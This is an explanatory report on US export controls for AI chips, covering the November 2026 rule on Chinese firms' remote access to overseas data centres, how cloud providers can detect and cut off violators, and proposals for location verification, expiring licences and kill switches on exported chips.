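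The exporter must also have "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of how the data centre will use the chips. Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a new data centre in Japan. The sale needs a licence if the operator has told its bank that a Beijing company will rent most of the building and the server maker has seen the business plan. If the operator has no tenants yet and nothing suggests that future tenants will be Chinese, the server maker can probably go ahead.

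Access can be "direct or indirect", so the Japanese operator cannot avoid the rule by renting the machines to a Singaporean reseller that it knows will pass them on to Beijing.

### Counting to 12 million

The rule applies when a data centre supplies covered companies with more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, and many newer chips have roughly 40,000. Nvidia sells some of the newer chips in racks of 72.

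12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 newer chips

300 ÷ 72 ≈ 4.2 racks

A provider can therefore supply four full racks of the newer chips without a licence, but not five. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need a little over six months for a training run of 10^25 operations. That is far too slow for a company that wants to compete with the best current models, but 758 H100s are enough to train a smaller model, adapt an existing one, or run a chatbot for many users.

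TPP measures the chips' maximum speed, not how much computing they do. A literal reading of the threshold would cover a customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 700 for a year, although the second gets about 160 times as much computing. BIS could fix this by averaging use over time, but then a provider could not tell on the first day of a rental whether it needed a licence.

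It is also unclear whether computing power rented by separate customers should be added together. BIS's summary of the rule refers to compute supplied to "companies", while its explanation refers to access for "an entity". A careful provider would add the totals together if, for example, two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 400 H100s in the same building. Neither would reach 12 million TPP alone, but together they would use about 12.7 million.

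The rule also adds up the computing power supplied from "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider supplies Chinese companies with 300 H100s from each of three linked sites, the total is about 14.2 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise providers with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves these customers. They also consider the threshold and the method of adding up sites important for companies to raise in comments to BIS.

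Fast links between clusters matter more for training a model than for running a finished one. A Chinese company that wants to train a large model gains relatively little by renting small clusters from three providers, because the clusters would lack such links. But it could run a copy of a chatbot at each of three sites with almost no loss of efficiency. The threshold is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use.

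### Changes after delivery

Section 744.24 can also apply to chips that arrived years ago. If a data centre in Japan has served only local customers and then starts supplying 1,000 H100s to a Hangzhou company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must obtain a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

Renting out computing power can fall under export law because a change in the chips' end use counts as an in-country transfer. The 2009 opinion did not address this because it considered the computing service, not the later use of the hardware. An operator can no longer assume it has met its export obligations once the chips are installed.

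BIS reviews applications case by case, which is surprisingly lenient given that an application to ship one of the newer, 40,000-TPP chips to China faces a presumption of denial. The difference makes some sense because BIS can require a provider to monitor a renter and stop the service if something goes wrong. But BIS has not yet shown what it will approve, and a provider cannot finance a data centre when approval depends on a case-by-case review.

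### The exemption for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. BIS argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could cover a large share of the computing that Chinese internet companies do abroad.

The exemption could also be difficult to apply because it depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is harder for a provider to check than where the customer has its headquarters. A company could rank videos on 5,000 rented chips during the day and train a general-purpose model on them at night. The night work would presumably need a licence, but the two can look similar from the outside, particularly as recommender systems increasingly use large models. The provider would have to trust the customer's description, inspect its work or watch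 for patterns of use that do not match the description.

### The February 2027 deadline

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold to these companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which suggests BIS would cut off their supply of new chips before it tried to stop them using the old ones. For an operator that plans to expand, losing access to next year's chips could cost more than losing a few Chinese customers. The threat is much weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

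The timetable is tight. A provider that applied for a licence on 1 December might not get a decision until 1 March, even if BIS met its usual 90-day limit. Comments on the rule close on 19 January, leaving BIS about four weeks to correct any problems before the deadline. BIS's news page listed no extension or amendment as of 5 December.

It is also unclear how much computing power an existing provider can add during the grace period. If it supplied 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company before the rule and adds another 1,000 in January, the grace period might cover only the first 1,000. A prudent provider would not add more until it had a licence.

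### What the rule leaves out

The table shows how the section would probably apply to several rentals, assuming that the provider knows the facts.

| Rental | Do the chips need a licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Beijing company rents 1,000 H100s from one provider in Japan | Yes; that is 15.8 million TPP |
| It rents 700 there | No; that is 11.1 million TPP |
| It rents 700 from each of three providers in Japan | Probably not, unless the sites are networked to work as one |
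| It rents 1,000 in Japan only to recommend products to shoppers | No |
| The Shanghai office of a German carmaker rents 1,000 in Japan | No; the company's headquarters are in Germany |
| The Beijing company rents 1,000 in Virginia | No; there is no export, reexport or in-country transfer |

The headquarters test is easy to apply to an established company but may be less reliable for a new one. A start-up with no Chinese parent could move its headquarters from Hangzhou to Singapore and fall outside the rule while its engineers stayed in China. If BIS discovered that the move existed only on paper, it might treat it as evasion.

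Data centres inside the United States are a larger omission. Rogelberg cites a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, which found that these data centres provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The report attributes most of that access to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. It estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers. At 40,000 TPP each, that would be 2.4 billion TPP, or 200 times the threshold that applies abroad. The estimate is very rough, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, but even the low end is more than 30 times the threshold.

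Some of these chips may not be used for Chinese AI research. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, and using chips to recommend videos would be exempt even if the chips were abroad. The US government also has more control over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Johor. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which suggested that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because American intelligence agencies can see more in the United States.

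Still, it is hard to justify treating a training run as a security threat in Japan but ignoring the same run in Virginia. Either way, the Chinese company can take the finished model home, and BIS no longer has a general control on exporting model weights. The November rule may make the omission of US data centres more important. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Rogelberg also cites, expects the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. If they cannot get licences for that capacity in Asia, some of the demand could move to the United States.

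The Remote Access Security Act could fill this gap. A congressional summary on CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item subject to US jurisdiction. That definition appears to cover the use of a chip in Virginia, so BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. BIS might not want to, since American cloud companies would lose some large customers.

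### Why the government wanted the rule

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones. The agency wanted to stop Chinese companies from remotely accessing computing power that they could not freely buy. It argues that models trained this way could help China's armed forces and intelligence services develop weapons, spy on or disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation.

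The argument is strongest for large clusters, which is presumably why the rule has a threshold. It is a weaker reason for treating companies differently based on where they are headquartered. Most Chinese customers are ordinary businesses, and BIS does not have to show that any particular one works with the armed forces. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether the Chinese government can obtain a private company's models when it wants them, as American officials generally assume it can.

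Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one, which could cause practical problems because companies will ask BIS what the unclear parts mean.

### Were earlier rentals legal?

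Lawyers' most serious objection is to the government's statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". If some of those data centres needed licences, their suppliers could face fines for sales they made years ago.

Operators have a good defence if they only rented out chips they had lawfully bought for their own business. They can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and Wiley concludes that American export controls did not bar data centres from providing such remote access before the November rule. The 90-day grace period also fits better with the view that the rentals had been lawful, although BIS could reply that it was only giving companies time to comply.

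The defence is weaker if a supplier delivered chips to a data centre that existed mainly to serve one Chinese company. If that company chose the machines, paid for them in advance and controlled them completely, BIS could argue that the company was the real end user. The delivery would then have needed a licence under the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies. The operator would reply that it owned the chips and sold a service. The answer probably depends on the details of each contract, so a general statement from BIS cannot settle it.

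BIS's May 2026 guidance on the 2023 requirement had already added to the uncertainty. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). A clarification can be worse than a new rule for a company that misread the law, because it also applies to past sales.

The guidance lets data centre operators that may have received chips without a required licence keep using and servicing them "until further notice", as Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains. Without this relief, General Prohibition 10 could make it an offence to keep the machines running. The relief covers only bona fide operators that otherwise follow the EAR, and it does not extend to the original sale. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*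 points out that BIS also directed companies to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, which may mean that it plans to look more closely at past transactions.

A provider with chips of doubtful origin therefore has to decide before 17 February whether to apply for a licence to serve its existing Chinese customers. If it applies, it will probably have to tell BIS who they are, which chips they use and when the service began, which could give BIS the evidence it needs to investigate how the chips got there. If it doesn't apply, it has to drop the customers, reduce their compute below the threshold or risk losing future supplies.

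## Detecting a breach in the cloud and cutting off the customer

A cloud provider can lock a customer out of its chips within minutes, but deciding whether to do so takes much longer. The provider first needs a reason to be suspicious, then has to find out who the customer really is and perhaps what the chips are computing. If it decides to cut off access, it must choose how much warning to give, what to do with the customer's stored data and models, and how to stop the customer from coming back under another name.

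The idea of giving cloud providers this job comes mainly from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed that providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do when they check for money laundering. A provider would secure its systems, keep records, verify what customers told it and, if necessary, refuse to serve them. The proposal was mainly about safety rules for the most powerful AI models, but enforcing an export rule takes much the same work. Heim and colleagues considered cutting off an account "highly feasible" because providers already control the hardware. They were less confident that providers could tell what a customer was computing.

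As of early December 2026, no cloud provider appears to have publicly cut off a named customer for breaking the rules on AI chips. The two best-documented cut-offs, both by Microsoft in 2025, were for other reasons. Microsoft suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy because of European sanctions, and disabled some services to an Israeli military unit under its terms of service.

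### How suspicion starts

Suppose a provider in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean company that says it designs drugs. The billing department notices that a bank account in Hangzhou pays the invoices, and an engineer notices that the people asking for technical support work for a different company. Neither fact proves much on its own, and if nobody compares them, the provider may do nothing. BIS could still argue that the provider knew both.

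Outside sources can also alert a provider to a possible breach. In the Nayara case, Microsoft only had to check the European Union's sanctions list, which named Nayara on 18 July 2025. In the Israeli case, Microsoft said in May 2025 that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken Microsoft's terms. In August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened another review only after those reports, and that review led it to act.

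A provider that becomes suspicious already has a lot of information. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and conversations with large and small companies to study what providers collect. The table is based on their findings, except for the row on ownership papers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Much of it |
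| Ownership papers | Only if it asks | Who controls the customer | Yes, with forged papers or stand-in owners |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | How much compute the customer gets | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes | Whether a large training run is likely | Partly, usually by accepting slower work |
| How hard each chip is working | At some providers | The same, in more detail | Partly, usually by accepting slower work |
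| Code, data and models | Not normally | What the customer is making | The provider would have to read them to know |

Billing records are the most reliable of these, and they can be used to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days gets 720,000 chip-hours. Even if the chips ran at their full 8-bit speed the whole time, they could perform only about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the customer cannot have completed a training run of 10^25 operations on them. But the records do not show whether the customer trained one large model, a hundred small ones, or none at all.

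A data centre operator that only rents out floor space has much less information. It can measure the electricity that a tenant's servers use and record who enters the building, but the tenant holds the billing records and customer names.

### Finding the real customer

To find out who is behind the Singaporean company, the provider needs information from company registries, banks and the customer itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a thorough check for risky customers. The seller collects the company's registration number, ownership shares, directors, intended use and the location of its computers. It compares the names with US government lists and uses specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden links. It then records how it resolved any red flags. The check is meant for chip exporters, but a cloud provider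 could do the same.

They rate the effectiveness of these checks as "medium". They rate comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business as "low", though it would still catch a company that claims to design drugs but employs no scientists. These ratings are judgements, and nobody seems to have measured how often such checks miss a concealed owner. Regulators could measure this by sending providers test applications from companies whose real owners the regulators already know, much as shops are tested for selling alcohol to minors.

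Shell companies are hard to detect because their papers can be genuine. If a lawyer in Singapore registers a company and names two local directors, the registry will confirm every detail the provider checks. The real owner may appear only in a private agreement that no database contains.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter identity checks, with providers logging all use under a verified identity and refusing large amounts of compute to anyone unverified. This would help investigators trace a breach afterwards, but it would not stop a shell company that had passed the identity check.

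A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a reseller sees one large account, while the reseller knows who the actual users are. The provider's contract can require the reseller to name them, but the reseller may not want to reveal its customers to a company that could poach them. An independent auditor could check the list without showing it to the provider. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much compute providers supply to each customer, which they also rate as "medium".

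A customer can also spread its work across several providers, none of which sees the total. This is not necessarily evasion, since the November 2026 rule adds up compute only within a data centre or across linked ones. But if a future rule limited a customer's total use, providers would have to report to someone who could combine their figures. Heim and colleagues recommend standardised reporting for this reason.

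Better checks also produce more false matches. Many Chinese company names look identical in English, and a search for a sanctioned director may turn up hundreds of people with the same name. A name match alone is a good reason to ask questions, but a provider should also match registration numbers and dates of birth before it shuts off a customer's servers.

### Telling what the chips are doing

The provider may also need to know whether the Singaporean company is really designing drugs. It could read the company's code, but this would expose trade secrets and perhaps patients' data. Researchers have therefore tried to identify workloads from physical signals. They mostly try to distinguish training, in which a model learns, from inference, in which a finished model answers requests.

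Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a method that a cloud provider could use on its own customers. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. They then taught a program to recognise training from these readings alone. It classified 98.2 per cent of runs correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the runs that were not training.

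These error rates would cause more trouble in a real data centre, where hidden training is probably rare. Suppose 1,000 customers say they only run finished models, and 10 of them are secretly training. The program would probably catch all 10, since it missed only 1.1 per cent of training runs, but it would also flag about 30 of the 990 honest customers. About three in four flagged customers would therefore be honest, so the provider could use the program to decide whom to question but not whom to cut off.

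Disguised training is harder to catch. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the program on types of disguise it had not encountered, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest ones. Their largest tests used eight chips, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a cluster of 1,000.

The November rule covers inference as well as training, so even a perfect training detector would leave many cases unresolved. Such a detector also could not confirm that a customer qualifies for the exemption for recommender systems, because companies train those systems too.

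According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training their models in China and running the finished models abroad. A foreign provider looking for secret training runs would then find very few.

### When the operator is the suspect

Everything so far assumes that the provider wants to catch the customer, but a foreign operator might be working with the customer or prefer not to know. The operator controls the billing records and the software that reads the chips, so it can send investigators false figures or replay old readings from an innocent job.

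An outside sensor is harder to fool. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy.

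They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing the program on each one after giving it examples of the others. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training runs for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, which rose to at least 98 per cent with an extra rule designed for that case. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The main drawback is that an inspector would have to install probes inside the data centre and make sure nobody tampered with them.

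A meter on the building's main power supply would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a way to detect large training runs from the rhythm of their power use. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. The cycle's speed drifts as parts heat up or slow down, so they used a technique from sonar that can follow a changing frequency. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

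If each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day were judged separately, a compliant data centre would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also assessed a whole day's periods together. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. With that much extra compute, a 30-day run would take between 58 and 110 days on the same chips.

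These results are promising, but the power data were modelled rather than measured in a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Inspectors would need permission to install the meter, and a foreign government may refuse.

Physical inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe allegations that the defendants in the Super Micro case showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to give the agency enough resources. It will therefore probably continue to depend on providers and private auditors for most of its information about customers.

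### Deciding and giving notice

The provider's lawyers and managers usually decide whether to cut off a customer, and they have to weigh incomplete evidence against the loss of that customer's business. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s bring in about $17.5 million a year, so a manager may accept a weak explanation rather than lose the revenue.

Contracts can reduce this temptation. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises data centres that host other companies' servers to make tenants promise to follow US law and regularly certify their uses. It also recommends that the landlord be able to inspect compliance and end the lease after a breach, preferably with the remaining rent due immediately. The landlord could then enforce the rules without losing income, though it may be hard to collect rent from a shell company.

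The Nayara case shows how much damage a sudden cut-off can do. The EU sanctioned the company mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 per cent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then suspended its services. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to the Indian provider Rediff for communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara said it also lost access to its own data. The company had about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and about 7 per cent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global, so a long outage could have affected many people with no connection to Rosneft.

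Nayara went to the Delhi High Court and accused Microsoft of breaking its contract. The court issued a notice on Monday, 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing. Nayara confirmed that its data was intact, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The court closed the case but let Nayara return if the problem recurred.

Microsoft restored the services before the court heard the arguments, so the restoration does not prove that it had misread the sanctions. Nayara also had problems that Microsoft did not cause. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery had to cut production because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. But if Microsoft could safely restore the services after a few days, it could probably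 have asked more questions before suspending them.

In the Israeli case, the customer had time to move its data before Microsoft acted. Microsoft announced its decision on 25 September 2025, about seven weeks after the newspaper reports. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft.

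Microsoft handled the evidence more carefully than the timing. It said it had relied on its own business records, including accounts and emails, and had not read the unit's stored files. Those records supported parts of the reporting, such as the use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions and left other work for the Israeli military in place. A provider investigating a chip breach could also rely on its own records, since its invoices would show how many chips a customer had rented.

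### Chip sellers that want no Chinese renters

The closest thing to a cut-off over AI chips in 2026 came from the cloud providers' own suppliers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Some sellers of Nvidia chips went further after the remote-access rule came into force. On 26 November, citing CNBC, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that these sellers had told smaller AI cloud companies they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms.

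A total ban is much stricter than the rule, which still allows smaller rentals. For the seller, a ban is easier to explain and leaves less room for argument about how a customer uses the chips. But it also excludes Chinese companies that have done nothing wrong and gives them no way to appeal.

The rule may already have had a large effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of this was probably business the rule was meant to stop. The figure does not show how much was lawful, or how much will resume if BIS grants licences.

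### What happens to data and models

After suspending an account, the provider still holds any files the customer hasn't removed. Some may contain data that belongs to other people, such as patients in a medical study. Deleting everything could harm those people and destroy evidence of the breach, but returning everything could give the customer the model it broke the rules to train.

The safest first step is usually to lock the customer's data without reading or deleting it. The provider can then return personal records and ordinary business files while it asks BIS about the models. The provider may have no clear legal reason to keep the models, because BIS has dropped its general control on exporting model weights. A contract could specify in advance how long the provider will keep the data and who may retrieve it.

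In many cases the customer will already have copied the model by the time the provider cuts off access. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which the customer could download in about two minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Even an hour's notice is enough, and a careful customer will have made copies throughout the project. Cutting off access can stop the next training run and make the finished model harder to offer to millions of users, but the customer will keep what it has learned from the project.

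### Keeping the customer out

A banned customer may return through a new company, which can take only a few days to register. The provider can compare the new applicant's directors, payment details and login devices with those of closed accounts, but only if it kept the records after closing them.

A banned customer can also go to a competitor. Providers could share a list of the companies they have banned, but one provider's mistake could exclude an innocent company from the whole market. Privacy and competition laws may also restrict such a list. The list would be fairer if providers shared only confirmed cases, let companies see why they were listed, and removed entries they could not support with evidence.

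### A graduated response

A provider can act against a customer without closing the account. Heim and colleagues mention several milder measures, including slowing the customer's access, reducing its resources or stopping a single workload. They compare this to a bank temporarily holding a suspicious payment.

| Step | When it makes sense | Cost to an innocent customer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
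| Query | Payments or ownership look odd | Some paperwork | A guilty customer starts copying its work |
| Throttling | The answers are incomplete | Slower work | The remaining compute is still useful |
| Suspension | There is good evidence of a barred owner or use | Work stops, but the data stays | The customer's own users lose a service |
| Termination | The provider confirms the breach, or gets no credible answer | Loss of the account | The customer returns under another name |

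When it sends a query, the provider can also refuse to rent the customer any more chips. This does little harm to an honest customer and prevents a suspicious one from expanding. Three working days should be enough to produce ownership papers, though a corporate group with a complicated structure might need longer.

The November rule's threshold counts the chips' maximum speed, so slowing them may not bring a customer below it, and the provider would have to take some of them away. If the customer is entitled to a smaller amount of compute, removing chips could solve the problem without a suspension.

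How quickly a provider should cut off a customer also depends on what the chips are doing. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a suspended customer might lose an hour of work plus the time spent suspended. A hospital that uses a model to read scans could face a much more serious problem within minutes. If the provider knows this, it can leave enough chips running for the hospital while it blocks everything else.

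Waiting also gives a customer who is in breach more time to use the chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 4.8 × 10^23 operations in a week, roughly a twentieth of a 10^25-operation training run. Suspending an innocent customer for that week would waste about $336,000 of rented time at $2 per chip-hour. The provider could refund it, but the customer might still miss a deadline. If a customer has answered every question and the only evidence is a doubtful name match, waiting a week before suspending the account is probably justified. If BIS has identified the owner as a military supplier, the provider should suspend the account the same day.

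The government has sometimes waited much longer, as with the May 2026 guidance that let operators keep running chips of doubtful origin. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that the Commerce Department should instead start revoking Chinese firms' access to unlawfully obtained chips. That would limit further use, but it would also punish operators that had misread the rules in good faith. BIS could start with the largest users and the cases with the strongest evidence, and give other operators a deadline to find new customers or apply for a licence.

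A provider should not use the early steps as an excuse to keep serving a customer it knows is barred. Once it is aware of a high probability that the customer is barred, it could itself be in breach if it keeps supplying large amounts of compute. Someone whose pay does not depend on the account should therefore decide when to stop asking questions. The same person could review complaints from suspended customers, within perhaps two working days when the customer's own users depend on the service.

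## Disabling chips after delivery

A cloud provider can lock out a renter, but it is much harder to stop a company that keeps diverted chips in its own building. As of December 2026, no major chip maker advertises an AI chip that it can switch off after delivery, and Nvidia denies having one. Congress may soon require exported chips to include a way to check whether they have been diverted, but a chip that failed the check would keep running.

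A government or chip maker could try to keep some control over delivered chips in four ways.

| Mechanism | Does it exist? | Effect on a diverted chip | If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing repairs and updates | Yes, as an ordinary business decision | It becomes harder to maintain over several years | No difference |
| Location verification | Nvidia offers optional software; checks strict enough for enforcement are closer to prototypes | None, but it may alert investigators | The checks fail, which is a warning sign |
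| Expiring operating licence | Common for software; a proposal for AI chips | It stops when the licence runs out | It still stops |
| Remote off switch | In phones and some farm machinery; a proposal for AI chips | It stops at once | It never receives the command |

### Refusing repairs and updates

A supplier can already refuse service to a customer without adding anything to the chip, and usually must do so if the customer is blacklisted. The effect is slow because existing software still works, and the owner can keep running today's models for years. Eventually, the owner may need newer software to run newer models efficiently, or an update to fix a security flaw.

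Companies other than Nvidia can also repair the chips. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of which handled up to 500 a month. If Nvidia refuses to do repairs, it therefore raises the owner's costs more than it reduces the number of working chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification can use the time a message takes to travel. It works in three steps:

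1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature proves that the reply came from the right chip, and the random number prevents the owner from preparing replies in advance. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

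maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the message travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip is usually much closer, since cables bend and network equipment adds delay. A late reply can make the chip seem farther away, but the chip cannot seem closer than it is.

Suppose the server is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan. Radio or laser links are about 50 per cent faster than fibre, but even with them, a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

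The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. A compliant data centre with a poor connection might fail the check repeatedly.

A smuggler could extract the chip's secret key and copy it to an ordinary computer in Johor, which would then answer the server in place of the chip in Shenzhen. Forwarding the server's messages to Shenzhen would not work, because the extra journey would take too long. If every chip has a different key, the smuggler has to extract the keys one at a time, which is slow and could damage the chips. Stealing a manufacturer's list of keys would be much worse, because it would expose all of them at once. The manufacturer can avoid keeping such a list if each chip generates its own key.

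Signed replies would also make inspections harder to fool, because dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case could not sign anything.

Location verification cannot show who is using a chip. If a barred company secretly rents 1,000 H100s in Johor, all of them will pass the location check. A chip that stops replying may also be broken, switched off or in storage, so somebody still has to investigate.

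Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already indicate which country a chip is in. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres, but would not elaborate to Reuters on whether it could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to install the software, and smugglers presumably would not install it.

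### Licences that expire

A chip that used expiring licences would need renewed permission to keep working. The issuer, which could be the chip maker or a government agency, would hold a secret signing key. Each chip would contain the matching public key, which can check the issuer's signature but cannot create one. A licence would be a short signed message that allowed one particular chip to run for, say, 90 days. The chip would then stop or slow down unless it received a new licence.

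Researchers at RAND described a version of this in 2024 as "offline licensing". The operator can download the licences elsewhere and carry them into the data centre on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection. The chip has to count its own running time or operations and store the total in memory that nobody can reset, because the operator could set back the clock on their computer.

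A smuggler who disconnected a chip could keep using it until its current licence expired. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100-class chips with fresh 90-day licences could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations before they stopped, about 60 per cent of a 10^25-operation training run. Weekly licences would cut that to about 5 per cent, but honest operators would have at most a week to fix a problem with renewals. An issuer could reduce that risk by sending the next licence well before the old one expired, though this would also give smugglers more time.

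Licences are more useful when combined with location checks. The issuer could refuse to renew a licence unless a recent check had shown that the chip was near Johor.

Some products already use parts of the technology needed to disable chips after delivery. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides a chip among several users, borrows licences from a server and slows down if it cannot renew them. But the owner can run the chip without that software. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlocked by buying a digital licence. An AI chip would need a similar lock on its main functions, and the lock would have to withstand owners with millions of dollars to spend on breaking it.

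### A remote off switch

A chip with a remote off switch keeps running until it receives a signed command to stop. This is more convenient for honest customers than needing permission to run, since their machines keep working if the issuer's systems fail. It is also easier to evade, because a smuggler can keep the chip off the internet or block the command.

Remote shutdown can work against thieves who do not expect it. In 2022 CNN reported that a Ukrainian dealer had remotely locked farm machinery that Russian troops had taken to Chechnya. The thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and they were reportedly looking for people who could get around the lock. AI chip smugglers would have much more warning, because their engineers would study the chips before the smugglers bought thousands of them.

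Licences and off switches would have little effect on chips already in use. Nvidia could in principle add a licence check to the firmware of older chips, but a smuggler would refuse the update. A government that wanted to be able to disable chips in 2030 would therefore need companies to build that ability into the chips they sell before then.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of detecting diversion. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print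 119–33* (2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way of checking for diversion, such as audits, attestations or signed replies to a trusted server |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after the law takes effect | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Optional for Commerce to require |
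| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch |

The June text does not require disabling chips or, strictly speaking, checking their location electronically. Commerce could instead accept periodic inspections or a signed statement from an American company that kept continuous control of the chips. It could also set stricter requirements for some countries and buyers than for others.

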